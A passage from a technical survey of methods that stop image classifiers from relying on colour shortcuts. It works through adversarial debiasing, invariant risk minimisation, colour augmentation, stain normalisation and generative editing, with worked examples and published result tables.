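E = Σᵢ L_y(i) − λ Σᵢ L_c(i),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The feature extractor and the label predictor minimise E, while the adversary maximises it, which means that it minimises its own loss. Each training step has four parts:

1. The network computes the features and, from them, a class prediction and a colour prediction.
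2. The label predictor takes an ordinary gradient step that lowers L_y.
3. The adversary takes an ordinary gradient step that lowers L_c.
4. The feature extractor takes a step along −(∂L_y/∂θ − λ ∂L_c/∂θ), where θ stands for its parameters. This lowers L_y and raises L_c.

Suppose that a small increase in one of the extractor's parameters would make colour easier to read, lowering the label loss by 0.3 and the adversary's loss by 0.5. With λ = 1, the increase would raise E by 0.2, so training reduces the parameter. With λ = 0.5, it would lower E by 0.05, so training increases the parameter despite the penalty.

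Ganin and Lempitsky implemented the fourth part with a *gradient reversal layer* between the features and the adversary. The layer passes the features on unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ during backpropagation. Ordinary training software can then train all three parts at once.

### Digits, dogs and cats

*Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to colour and added a term that rewards the extractor when the adversary's colour predictions are uncertain. Without such a term, the extractor can raise the adversary's loss by making its predictions confidently wrong. The features would then still reveal the colour, for example by leading the adversary to predict green for every red digit.

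The researchers gave each of the ten digits its own mean colour and drew the colour of each training image from a normal distribution around that mean. The test digits had random mean colours. At every variance they tried, from 0.02 to 0.05, their method beat standard training and a penalty called the confusion loss, which pushes the colour predictions towards equal probabilities. Their method performed about as well as a network trained and tested on greyscale digits. The adversary needed no hand-made colour labels, because they took its targets from shrunken copies of the images, with each channel reduced to eight levels.

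A second experiment used photographs. One training set contained only bright dogs and dark cats, and another only dark dogs and bright cats, so the link between brightness and species was reversed between the two sets. The networks were 18-layer residual networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

| Method | Trained on bright dogs and dark cats, tested on the opposite set | Same, full test set | Trained on dark dogs and bright cats, tested on the opposite set | Same, full test set |
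|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 75.0% | 92.5% | 66.5% | 85.2% |
| Greyscale images | 83.7% | 94.8% | 71.9% | 86.9% |
| Confusion loss | 85.3% | 95.2% | 78.1% | 90.4% |
| Gradient reversal alone | 83.6% | 94.6% | 78.1% | 90.1% |
| Kim and colleagues | 90.3% | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.8% |

Greyscale conversion helped less than the full method because the shortcut was brightness, which the conversion preserves. The opposite sets give better evidence than the full test set, whose true labels are not public. The columns for the full test set instead measure agreement with another network trained on all 25,000 labelled images.

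### Why removing all colour information also removes shape

In the noisy digits, shape predicts colour, because most red digits have label 1 and most digits with label 1 are a 5 or higher. Given only the shape, an adversary would predict the colour correctly in 0.85 × 0.75 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 67.5% of training images, so the penalty also applies to shape information.

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a lower limit on the resulting errors. They were studying decisions about people that should not depend on a sensitive attribute such as race, but the theorem holds for any two groups. If a classifier's predictions are statistically independent of colour, then

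error(red) + error(green) ≥ |P(Y=1 | red) − P(Y=1 | green)|.

To prove this, suppose that a share r of the red images and a share g of the green images have label 1. If the classifier's predictions are independent of colour, it predicts label 1 for the same share q of each colour. It must then be wrong on at least a share |q − r| of the red images and |q − g| of the green images, because the predicted and true shares can differ only through errors. By the triangle inequality, the two error rates add up to at least |r − g|.

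In the pooled noisy digits, r is 0.85 and g is 0.15, so if a classifier's predictions are independent of colour, its error rates on red and green digits add up to at least 0.7. Red and green are equally common, so its average error is at least 35% and its accuracy on the training distribution is at most 65%. The shape rule reaches 75%, which is possible only because its predictions depend statistically on colour. It predicts label 1 for 67.5% of the red digits and 32.5% of the green ones. An adversary that fully succeeded would therefore rule out the shape rule.

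The bound is loose here, since a classifier that can use only shape and colour reaches at most 59% under this constraint. Even to reach 59%, it has to use colour in reverse, for instance by giving label 0 to some red digits that are clearly sevens. The constraint also reduces accuracy more as the alignment rate rises. In the symmetric tissue data, where the alignment rate is 0.98, the bound limits accuracy on the training distribution to 52%, even though a perfect tumour detector would score 100%.

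*Invariant Risk Minimization* describes the same problem for methods that match features between two sources of data. If 50% of patients at one hospital and 90% at another have a disease, a classifier using matched features must predict the disease equally often at both. The paper gives 20% as the highest possible accuracy at the second hospital, which seems to be a mistake, because a classifier that predicts the disease in half of the cases there could still be right in 60%.

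Adversarial training can therefore help only if it does not fully achieve its goal. The following table shows the lowest average cross-entropy losses that the label predictor and the adversary could reach with different features on the noisy digits.

| The features contain | Label loss | Adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither cue | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Shape only | 0.562 | 0.631 |
| Shape and colour | 0.354 | 0 |

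The extractor minimises the label loss minus λ times the adversary's loss. Of these three options, shape and colour together give the lowest value when λ is below 0.33, shape alone does between 0.33 and about 2.1, and empty features do above that. These thresholds are rough because a real network can also keep part of a cue, but they show that a stronger penalty is not always better.

The results for dogs and cats fit this account. Every training image was aligned, so features that carried no information about brightness could not have separated the two classes in training. But the networks' predictions matched the reference labels on up to 96.4% of a mixed test set, so the networks must have kept features that were correlated with brightness in the training images.

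The choice of λ therefore matters. *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation* (2020), which penalises an estimate of the mutual information between features and colour, recommends the highest λ at which the network still fits the training labels. This is sensible for digits without label noise, since shape can fit those labels perfectly. In the noisy digits, shape alone fits the training labels worse than shape and colour together, so following this advice strictly would leave the shortcut in place.

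### Two ways to spare the shape

The penalty falls on shape because shape and colour are both correlated with the label. A *class-conditional adversary* avoids this by comparing only images of the same class. The developer trains one adversary per class or gives a single adversary the class label as an input. Within each class, the features must then have the same distribution in red and green images, but they can differ between classes.

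In the noisy digits, the shape rule meets this condition exactly. Among images with label 1, 75% of the red ones and 75% of the green ones show a digit of 5 or higher, so an adversary given the label gains no information about colour from shape. Zhao and Gordon's bound no longer applies, because the predictions may differ between the colours as much as the labels do. Guessing the majority colour of each class is right 85% of the time, so the adversary's accuracy should be compared with 85% instead of 50%.

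The class-conditional condition fails if colour is correlated with a legitimate difference within a class. Suppose one hospital sends mostly advanced tumours and the other mostly early ones. Features that help recognise advanced tumours would then reveal the hospital even among tumour images, and the adversary would penalise them. Arjovsky and colleagues make this objection more generally. They argue that when the relation between input and label is the same in every setting but some inputs are more common in one setting than in another, no informative features satisfy the condition exactly, except in rare coincidences. They accept that the condition could work on their digits, because the mix of shapes is the same in every setting.

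The method also needs both colours in every class. In the symmetric tissue data, each class has only eight images in the rarer colour. A flexible adversary can memorise those eight, and its gradient then carries little information about how colour appears in new images.

The other repair is to weight the data before applying an ordinary adversary. As Zhao and Gordon note, their bound imposes no constraint when label and group are independent. The weights from the previous section, 0.59 for aligned digits and 3.33 for conflicting ones, make them independent. After weighting, half of the red digits and half of the green ones have label 1, so shape predicts colour no better than chance and the adversary does not penalise the use of shape.

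An adversary can still help even though these weights already make colour useless for predicting the label. The effect of the weights on the label loss fades once a large network fits every training image, whereas a penalty on the features can continue to act. The drawback is that the adversary is also limited by the small effective sample size, which is 63 images for the symmetric tissue data. The weighted condition is also slightly weaker than the class-conditional one, because it allows features that reveal colour in opposite ways in the two classes, as long as the effects cancel overall.

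### A comparison on colour and greyscale photographs

Wang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition*, compared an ordinary adversary with simpler methods. They used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They converted 5% of the training images to greyscale in five classes and 95% in the other five, so whether a training image is in colour indicates which five classes it probably belongs to. They tested every network on two copies of the standard test set, one in colour and one in greyscale.

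An 18-layer residual network with standard training on the skewed set classified 89.0% of the colour images correctly. The same architecture trained only on greyscale images, which contain less information, reached 93.0% on those colour images.

One method in the comparison trains a classifier with 20 outputs, one for each pair of class and colour type. It then divides each output probability by the pair's frequency in the training data, which removes the advantage of common pairs. The developer can predict the class with the highest single corrected output, or add the two corrected outputs for each class and predict the class with the highest total.

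The second, *domain-independent training*, uses shared features but two separate heads, one trained only on colour images and the other only on greyscale images. At test time, it adds the two heads' scores for each class. With the noisy digits, this sum cancels the effect of colour. For a digit whose shape points to label 1, a head trained on red images gives log-odds of 1.10 from shape plus 1.73 because most red images have label 1. A head trained on green images gives 1.10 − 1.73. The sum is 2.20, all of it from shape. This assumes that each head recognises shape equally well on images of the other colour.

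The table gives the averages of five runs, with a margin of two standard deviations on the mean accuracy. To measure bias, the researchers calculated what share of each class's predictions came from whichever test set produced more of them. They subtracted 0.5 and averaged over the classes, so 0 is ideal and 0.5 is the maximum.

| Method | Colour images | Greyscale images | Mean accuracy | Bias |
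|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.0% | 88.0% | 88.5 ± 0.3% | 0.074 |
| Oversampling rare combinations | 89.2% | 89.1% | 89.1 ± 0.4% | 0.066 |
| Adversary with confusion loss | 83.8% | 83.9% | 83.8 ± 1.1% | 0.101 |
| Adversary with gradient reversal and projection | 84.6% | 83.5% | 84.1 ± 1.0% | 0.094 |
| 20 outputs, uncorrected, added | 88.3% | 86.4% | 87.3 ± 0.3% | 0.844 (as printed) |
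| 20 outputs, corrected, highest | 91.3% | 89.3% | 90.3 ± 0.5% | 0.040 |
| 20 outputs, corrected, added | 91.2% | 89.4% | 90.3 ± 0.5% | 0.040 |
| Adjusting all test predictions to a target distribution | 89.2% | 88.0% | 88.6 ± 0.4% | 0.054 |
| Two heads, using the one for the image's type | 89.2% | 88.7% | 88.9 ± 0.4% | 0.069 |
| Two heads, scores added | 92.4% | 91.7% | 92.0 ± 0.1% | 0.004 |

The value of 0.844 exceeds the measure's maximum, so it must be a misprint. On the colour images, with the greyscale-trained network's accuracy as the ceiling, adding the two heads' scores gives a recovered share of (92.4 − 89.0)/(93.0 − 89.0) = 85%. Oversampling recovers 5%. The adversaries have negative shares because they left the network less accurate than standard training did. They also left it more biased than standard training did.

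Without random crops and mirror images of the training photographs, oversampling's mean accuracy fell to 79.2%, because the network overfitted the repeated images. Using only the head for the image's type worked poorly because that head was trained on just 250 images of each of its rare classes.

The bound partly explains why the adversaries failed. In training, 95% of the colour images come from one half of the classes, but only 5% of the greyscale images do. A network whose predictions were independent of colour could therefore tell the two halves apart with at most 55% accuracy. Wang and colleagues also found that features useful for recognising objects reveal colour even without any skew. They trained a network on colour images alone, and a linear classifier could still use its features to separate colour from greyscale images with 82% accuracy. Suppressing that information probably damages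 features that the network needs.

The result was similar when the two types of image differed in source, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, instead of colour. Standard training reached 79.4%, the adversaries 74.1% and 73.1%, and the two heads 83.5%. On the CelebA faces, where gender was the shortcut for 34 attributes, the adversary again did worse than standard training, with a mean average precision of 71.9% against 74.7%. Oversampling did best, at 77.6%, ahead of the two heads at 76.3%. Wang and colleagues attribute oversampling's better result to the milder skew and larger dataset, which make overfitting less likely.

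These results seem to contradict those of Kim and colleagues, who found that gradient reversal alone improved accuracy. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Kim and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which already had good shape features, while Wang and colleagues trained from scratch. Kim and colleagues' dog and cat images also included no conflicting examples, so standard training had little to correct its reliance on colour. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, 5% of the images conflicted, and standard training was already only four points below the ceiling on colour images.

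### When an adversary only appears to succeed

An adversary's accuracy can fall to chance during training while the features still contain the information it was trained to predict. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed this with tweets. They trained a network to predict sentiment while an adversary tried to predict the tweet author's race, using labels inferred from location and language. After 50 passes through the data, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time (chance was 50%). They then froze the features and trained a new classifier with the same architecture on the same data. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training.

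The adversary had removed some of the information, since a new classifier reached 64.5% on features trained without an adversary. For age, the corresponding figures were 59.4% without an adversary and 57.3% with one, so most of the information remained. Larger adversaries, stronger penalties and several adversaries at once all helped somewhat, but none removed all the information. When λ was above 5, training on the main task became too unstable to be useful.

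A likely explanation is that the extractor is trained only against the current adversary at each step, so it can keep moving the information to where that adversary cannot yet detect it. A new classifier trained on frozen features faces a fixed target. The same gap appears in Wang and colleagues' work with colour and greyscale images. After adversarial training, a new linear classifier could still separate the two with 78.2% accuracy, down from 99.0%. They took this as confirmation that the adversary worked, but 78.2% is far above chance.

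A developer should therefore freeze the features and train a new probe instead of relying on the adversary's accuracy. The probe needs images in which colour and class are unrelated, such as randomly recoloured digits. On the original training digits, it could predict colour with 67.5% accuracy from shape alone, and the developer would mistake this for leftover colour information. Elazar and Goldberg balanced their data for the same reason.

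### Supplying the colour instead of removing it

A network learns colour features because they lower the loss. Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, in *BAdd*, remove that incentive by giving the colour to the last layer directly during training. They compute a vector b that encodes the colour, either by training a separate colour classifier or by converting the colour labels to vectors. They add b to the network's features h, so the class probabilities during training are

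softmax(W(h + b) + ρ),

where W and ρ are the weights and biases of the last layer. After training, they drop b, freeze the features and retrain only the last layer on h.

They argue that when a batch in ordinary training contains a few conflicting images, the high loss on those images makes the network rely less on colour after the next step. This raises the loss on the aligned images, which are far more numerous, so the following steps restore the colour rule. If b already accounts for the aligned images, their loss stays low throughout, and the conflicting images can shape the features without later steps undoing the change.

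The log-odds for the noisy digits suggest why the features should end up encoding shape. The best prediction adds log-odds of 1.73 from colour to 1.10 from shape, so if b supplies the colour term, h has only the shape term left to learn. Unlike an ordinary adversary, the method does not penalise shape information for being correlated with colour. Fazla and Hashemi's staged training is similar in this respect.

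An earlier version of the paper, *BAdd* (2024), reports results on digits with coloured backgrounds. As the alignment rate rose from 0.99 to 0.999, the method's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 91.7%. At 0.999, about 60 of the 60,000 training images would be conflicting. On Waterbirds, the method's worst-group accuracy was 92.9% and its average accuracy was 93.6%.

The method can also handle several shortcuts by adding one vector for each. Sarridis and colleagues tested this on digits whose background and foreground colours were both correlated with the class, and reported an accuracy 27.5 percentage points above the best earlier method. Handling several shortcuts together is useful when removing one would only lead the network to use another, but the developer has to know all of them in advance.

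This objective does not prevent the features from containing colour. If b describes the colour poorly, the network can still reduce its loss by learning the part that b misses. Retraining the last layer on the original biased data could then bring the shortcut back, because any colour left in h would again help to predict the labels. The method also needs some conflicting images. If every training image is aligned, b can explain all the labels, which leaves little training signal for h.

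### Invariant risk minimisation

All these methods require each image's colour. *Invariant Risk Minimization* introduced the noisy digits along with a method, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), that requires only the *environment* each image comes from. An environment is a part of the data collected under its own conditions. IRM relies on the colour shortcut being stronger in some environments than in others.

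The principle is to find features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. With the usual losses, this means that the probability of each label given the features must be the same across environments. In the first training environment of the noisy digits, 80% of the red images have label 1, and in the second 90% do, so colour does not meet this condition. Shape does, because it agrees with the label in 75% of images in both environments.

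Giving the two environments different weights would not achieve this, because colour predicts the label better than shape in each of them and therefore in any mixture. Arjovsky and colleagues prove more generally that minimising the worst loss across environments amounts to minimising some weighted average of their losses.

Searching for such features directly would require solving one optimisation problem inside another. The practical version, IRMv1, multiplies the network's output Φ by a number w that is fixed at 1, and checks whether a small change in w would lower the loss. It minimises

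Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ (∂Rₑ(wΦ)/∂w at w = 1)² ],

where Rₑ is the average loss in environment e. If the slope is zero in every environment, no environment would benefit from making the predictions more or less confident.

A colour rule fitted to the pooled digits is 85% confident in every prediction. In the first environment it is right 80% of the time, so it is overconfident and has a slope of 0.087. In the second it is right 90% of the time, so it is underconfident and has a slope of −0.087. The shape rule is 75% confident and right 75% of the time in both environments, so both slopes are zero.

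The penalty weight λ has to be large because these slopes are small once squared. For the most accurate pooled classifier, which combines both cues, the squared slopes add up to 0.0067. The shape rule's loss, summed over the two environments, is 0.42 higher than that classifier's, so the shape rule becomes preferable only if λ is greater than about 60. The published experiment used a λ of about 91,257 after a warm-up of 190 iterations, and *Fishr* (2021) reports that these settings came from a random search over 50 trials. Training accuracy is not a useful criterion in such a search, because the shape rule is less accurate on the training data than the colour shortcut.

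IRM raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 66.9%, a recovered share of 89%, but training accuracy fell from 87.4% to 70.8%, as one would expect when a network relies less on a useful cue. Some dependence on colour remained. Among images with very high or very low scores, the probability of label 1 still differed between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect this is because there are few such images.

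These digits suit the method better than many datasets would, because a small network cannot easily fit every training image when a quarter of the labels are wrong. A large network often can, as Delzer and Bender's tissue classifier did. Its loss and the slopes would then be close to zero in both environments, even if it classified the aligned images by colour and memorised the rest.

The choice of environments matters just as much. Using hospitals as the environments would not expose the colour rule in the symmetric data, because each hospital has only one colour cast. A classifier that follows the rule predicts a 98% chance of a tumour at one hospital and a 2% chance at the other. It is correctly calibrated at both, so its slopes are zero and the rule goes unpenalised. The developer would need environments that each contain both casts but differ in how strongly the cast is linked to the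 diagnosis, such as two periods in which the hospitals received different mixes of patients.

*Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) tested IRM on another version of coloured digits, with two labels and two colours per label, using two choices of environments. The first gave each label a single fixed colour within each of four environments. The second used two environments, with each label's two colours in a ratio of 60 to 40 in one and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM did no better than standard training in either case, although greyscale training worked perfectly. IRM's principle predicts this result if the two labels had no colours in common, because each colour would then indicate the same label with certainty in every environment.

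*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* varied the original digits and found that IRMv1 can fail even when one cue is stable. The failure was clearest when the researchers swapped the cues' roles, so that colour had a stable link to the label and shape had a changing one. It was harder to see when shape was the stable cue, as in the original experiment. IRMv1 may fail because it checks only one slope per environment, whereas the full principle requires the label probabilities to match across environments for every value of the features. A network has many scores to adjust, so it can bring a few slopes to zero without meeting the full requirement.

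## Changing the colours in the training images

A developer can change the training images so that colour no longer predicts the label, whereas reweighting and feature penalties leave the images as they are. Greyscale conversion requires the least knowledge, because the developer only needs to know that colour is irrelevant. Recolouring an object requires a way to find it, and correcting a tissue stain requires a model of how dyes produce colour. Generative methods require still more, such as a pretrained model that can edit images or an expert who can recognise the classes.

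### Greyscale conversion

The usual conversion replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with a single brightness:

brightness = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B.

The weights differ because the human eye is most sensitive to green. A fully red stroke (255, 0, 0) becomes 76, and a fully green one (0, 255, 0) becomes 150. Only the green digits contain pixels brighter than 76, so a rule based on brightness would be exactly as accurate on the noisy digits as the colour rule. The greyscale networks in *Invariant Risk Minimization* did about as well at test as in training, so their images can't have kept this difference in brightness.

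Converting images to greyscale with equal channel weights turns both red and green into 85, but yellow, (255, 255, 0), becomes 170. The developer can then rescale each image so that its brightest pixel is 255. This removes differences in overall brightness, including any that are real evidence about the class, but leaves differences in sharpness.

### Colour jitter and channel shuffling

*Colour jitter* shifts the hue, saturation, brightness and contrast of each training image by random amounts, which usually change on each pass through the data. The images stay in colour, but colour becomes a less reliable cue. The size of this effect depends on the range of the shifts.

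Hue is an angle on a circle, with red at 0 degrees and green at 120. Suppose the jitter shifts each digit's hue by up to 90 degrees in either direction, with all shifts equally likely. Red digits then have hues between −90 and 90 degrees, and green digits between 30 and 210. A third of the jittered digits fall in the overlap, where hue gives no information about the original colour. In the other two thirds, hue still identifies the original colour with certainty.

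The unaltered test digits are pure red or pure green, and both colours lie outside the overlap. The most accurate classifier on the jittered data would therefore still use colour to classify every test digit whose colour and shape indicate different classes, and its test accuracy would still be 10%.

With shifts of up to 150 degrees, both pure colours lie inside the overlap. A pure red jittered digit is then equally likely to have started out red or green, so the best classifier has to rely on shape. The range therefore has to exceed the 120-degree gap between the class colours. Shifts of up to 180 degrees, which cover the whole circle, are safer because a network does not treat neighbouring hues separately. The pink and purple casts of tissue images are closer together, so a smaller range would cover the gap between them.

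*Channel shuffling* puts the three colour channels of each image in a random order. Pure red and pure green digits each become red, green or blue with equal probability, so shuffling removes the shortcut from the noisy digits. But it only rearranges the three values, so a red digit still has one bright channel and a yellow digit still has two, and a network could use this to tell them apart.

Alterations that don't change colour help very little. *A2* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied random crops and rotations to digits in ten colours, with an alignment rate of 99.5%. Accuracy on conflicting test images rose only from 33.4% to 33.8%. Altering only the conflicting training images raised it to 37.1%, while altering only the aligned ones lowered it to 24.9%. At an alignment rate of 95%, altering all the images reduced accuracy from 83.9% to 80.0%.

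### Random recolouring

If a simple rule can separate an object from its colour, the developer can give the object a random colour that does not depend on its label. For the noisy digits, the developer keeps the brightness of the strokes and colours each digit red or green with equal probability. Colour then agrees with the label in 50% of the images, while shape still agrees in 75%.

Reweighting produces the same proportions as recolouring but loses precision. All 60,000 recoloured digits count equally, whereas the effective sample size after reweighting was 30,600. For the symmetric tissue data, the effective sample size is 800 with recolouring and 63 with reweighting. However, recolouring adds no new shapes or tissue, so a class with little variety still has little afterwards.

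Recolouring avoids two other weaknesses of reweighting. The effect of weights fades once a large network fits every training image. If the developer instead draws new colours on each pass, the network sees the same digit with the same label in both colours, so a colour rule can never fit the data. Mislabelled images also do less harm with recolouring. When 2% of the labels in the tissue data are wrong, the mislabelled images carry a quarter of the total weight after reweighting but remain 2% of the images after recolouring.

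The developer should run every image through the same recolouring program, including those that keep their original colour. If only the red digits went through it, rounding errors or rough edges could reveal which digits had been red. For photographs, the program also needs an accurate outline of the object, or it will recolour part of the background.

### Where colour is real evidence

All of these methods assume that changing the colour does not change the correct label. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) prove in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* that if an alteration changes the correct label but the training label stays the same, a model that fits the altered data perfectly must be wrong about some images. For example, if a ripe tomato is recoloured green but keeps the label "ripe", a network that learns this label will probably call real unripe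 tomatoes ripe as well.

Average accuracy can hide such errors. In their main experiment, Balestriero and colleagues varied the strength of random cropping, not colour changes, when training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Cropping improved average accuracy, but accuracy on the "barn spider" class fell from 68% to 46%. They argue that colour jitter also preserves the label only up to a certain strength, which differs between classes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) cites their ImageNet experiments as evidence that both cropping and colour jitter affect classes differently.

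Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that ambiguous labels explain much of the apparent harm from cropping. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one class but have only one label. When the researchers accepted any plausible label, the number of classes that lost more than four percentage points of accuracy fell from 83 to 37. "Barn spider" no longer lost accuracy and did best with the strongest cropping.

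Where the harm was real, it often came from how a related class was augmented. A tight crop of a car can look like a picture of a wheel, but its training label is still "car", so the network learns to call wheels cars. The remedy is to crop cars less. Balestriero and colleagues had instead stopped augmenting the classes that lost accuracy, which did not help. Kirichenko and colleagues adjusted the augmentation of the classes that the network wrongly predicted, and improved accuracy on the affected classes by 2.5%. They report that their findings also hold for colour jitter.

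In the tomato example, recolouring the ripe tomatoes would cause errors on the unripe ones. A developer can find such errors by comparing the range of class accuracies with and without the colour changes. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) uses this measure and reports that its training method limits the increase in the range.

### Changing only the light

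A developer can also restrict the changes to those that lighting could produce. *Planckian jitter* (Zini, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2022) picks a random temperature between 3,000 and 15,000 kelvin and multiplies the image's three channels by the colour of the light that an ideal glowing body would emit at that temperature. It then changes the brightness and contrast. The result looks like the same scene in warmer or cooler light.

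Zini and colleagues tested it in self-supervised training, where a network learns without labels by giving similar features to two altered versions of the same image. They then trained a linear classifier on the features. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs, which they shrank to 32 × 32 pixels. Colour helps to classify the flowers.

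| Colour changes in training | CIFAR-100 | Flowers-102 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.93% | 36.47% |
| Default jitter, including random greyscale | 59.93% | 30.00% |
| Default jitter without greyscale | 41.96% | 36.96% |
| Brightness and contrast only | 31.78% | 41.96% |
| Planckian jitter | 47.31% | 42.75% |
| Features from default and Planckian jitter, joined | 63.54% | 51.66% |

The default jitter gave the worst result on flowers, mostly because of its random greyscale step. Without that step, accuracy on both flowers and CIFAR-100 was almost the same as with no colour changes. The step helped on CIFAR-100, presumably because it forced the network to use shape and texture.

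Default jitter did less harm in larger photographs. With features learned from ImageNet and images of 224 × 224 pixels, it beat Planckian jitter on flowers, 93.16% to 90.29%. Zini and colleagues suggest that shape and texture are informative enough at that size. Planckian jitter still led on a set of texture photographs, 77.42% to 71.44%. Joining the features of the two networks again worked best, reaching 80.49% on the textures. Joining the features of two networks that both used default jitter reached 73.47%, so the gain did not come simply from having more features.

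These experiments show how colour changes harm a classifier when colour is useful, but none of them tested a colour shortcut. Planckian jitter could not remove the colour shortcut in the noisy digits. It multiplies each colour channel by a number, and a pure red digit has zero green and blue, so the digit stays pure red under every simulated light. The method is better suited to a shortcut that comes from lighting, such as a yellowish tint from one camera.

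### Stain normalisation and augmentation

The colours in these tissue slides come mainly from two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei purple, and eosin turns their surroundings pink. *Stain normalisation* estimates the colour of each dye on a slide and replaces it with the dye's colour on a reference slide, while keeping the amount of dye at each point.

The calculation uses logarithms because each layer of dye absorbs a fixed share of the light that reaches it. If some amount of dye lets half the green light through, twice that amount lets a quarter through. The *optical density* is minus the base-10 logarithm of the share that gets through, so it is 0.30 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, in proportion to the amount of dye. For each pixel,

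OD = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂,

where OD contains the optical densities of the three channels, v₁ and v₂ are the colours of the two dyes, and a₁ and a₂ are their amounts. The method estimates v₁ and v₂ from the slide, solves for the amounts, and rebuilds the image with the reference colours. Unlike greyscale conversion, this preserves the colour difference between nuclei and their surroundings.

*Stain augmentation* uses the same equation but randomly varies the dye amounts or colours during training. As with hue jitter, the variation has to be wide enough to cover the colour difference between the hospitals.

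Some simpler methods only match average colours, which can remove real evidence when hospital and diagnosis are correlated. Suppose a tumour makes a patch 10 units more purple, and the stain at hospital A adds another 20. If 98% of the patches from A and 2% of those from B show tumours, the hospitals' averages are 29.8 and 0.2. Subtracting the difference of 29.6 from every patch from A would leave its tumours at 0.4 and healthy patches from B at 0, removing nearly all the real colour difference between a typical tumour and a typical healthy patch.

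The developer can avoid this by averaging each class separately at each hospital and giving both classes equal weight. The hospital averages are then 25 and 5, and their difference of 20 is the effect of the stain. However, this estimate would be rough with only eight conflicting images per group.

Even an accurate correction may not be enough, because Howard and colleagues reported in 2021 that hospital signatures can remain after normalisation. Slides from two hospitals can also differ in sharpness, scanner noise or file compression, none of which depends on the dyes. A developer can check for these differences by training a probe to identify the hospital from normalised patches, using equal numbers of healthy and tumour patches from each hospital.

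Training on many more images does not necessarily remove the problem. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, cite evidence that pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on tissue images for use in many tasks, can encode differences between scanners and in how laboratories prepare tissue. Encoding these differences can severely reduce diagnostic accuracy.

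### Translating aligned images

When no simple rule can change the colour, a generator can learn the change from existing conflicting images. The method of An and colleagues, also called A2, does this without colour labels:

1. It trains a deliberately biased classifier with the loss from *Learning from Failure* and takes the images with the highest ordinary loss, usually ten, as conflicting.
2. It trains StyleGAN2, which turns a list of 512 numbers into an image, on the biased data.
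3. It makes a copy of this generator and trains the copy on the selected images, while keeping the similarities between generated images the same as before.
4. For each aligned image, it finds the numbers from which the first generator reproduces that image and gives them to the second. A red 0 then comes out as a bluish 0 and keeps its label.

The final classifier trains on the original and translated images together. The table gives accuracy on conflicting digits. DisEnt, the other method shown, swaps colour features between images inside the network.

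| Alignment rate | Standard training | DisEnt | A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.5% | 33.36% | 60.96% | 67.47% |
| 99% | 57.28% | 75.99% | 70.68% |
| 98% | 73.24% | 79.69% | 76.93% |
| 95% | 83.88% | 87.29% | 86.09% |

A2 beat the other two only at the highest alignment rate, where its accuracy on aligned digits fell from 99.9% to 93.0%. With a single conflicting image per class, it reached 23.7% accuracy on conflicting digits, compared with 14.2% for standard training.

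The method depends on selecting conflicting images in the first step. At an alignment rate of 99.5%, all the selected digits were conflicting. On photographs of faces, with age as the class and gender as the shortcut, only 60% of the selected images were conflicting. Training on the wrongly selected images leads the second generator to reproduce the original bias.

Arora and Mazumder (2024), in *Hybrid Sample Synthesis-based Debiasing of Classifier in Limited Data Setting*, do without a generator. They blend each presumed conflicting image pixel by pixel with an aligned image of the same class:

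x_h = αx_c + (1 − α)x_a.

For the coloured digits, α is 0.9, so a green 3 blended with a red 3 is mostly green, with a faint red 3 over it. The method is meant for small datasets, where repeating the same few conflicting images leads to overfitting. With 3,000 digits and an alignment rate of 99%, there are only 30 conflicting images. Standard training reached 39.5% on this dataset, and DebiAN, an existing debiasing method, scored 3.6 points lower. The blends add some variety, but each still gets most of its shape from one of the same 30 digits.

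### Editing images with pretrained models

BiasEdit, the method of Seo and colleagues, needs no conflicting images. It starts from the list of keywords described earlier. For each class, it considers only the keywords that make the class more likely and treats the one with the highest mutual information as the shortcut.

Both conditions are necessary. Without the ranking by mutual information, the method chose rare words, such as "apple" for the digit 0 and "stick" for 1, because a word that appears in only one image predicts that image's class perfectly. With the ranking alone, it chose "pink" for both digits, since mutual information is also high when a keyword makes a class less likely. With both, it chose "red" for 0 and "orange" for 1.

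The method then uses an image-editing model to make two new versions of each training image from written instructions. The first version changes the shortcut and keeps the class, for example by turning a red 0 into a 0 of another colour. The second changes the class and keeps the shortcut, for example by turning the red 0 into a red 7, which is labelled 7. The classifier trains on the original images and both edited versions.

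Seo and colleagues tested BiasEdit on four datasets in which every training image was aligned. The shortcuts were colour for classifying digits, gender for classifying faces by age, fur brightness for telling dogs from cats, and background for classifying birds by type in Waterbirds. The table gives accuracy on conflicting and then aligned test images, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Digits | Faces | Dogs and cats | Waterbirds |
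|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.56% / 99.96% | 37.96% / 99.32% | 20.03% / 97.32% | 21.74% / 95.09% |
| *Learning from Failure* (LfF) | 1.13% / 99.98% | 39.52% / 97.88% | 30.35% / 83.45% | 39.91% / 83.47% |
| LfF+BE, an improved version | 0.66% / 100.00% | 34.20% / 90.53% | 40.12% / 71.62% | 63.11% / 48.37% |
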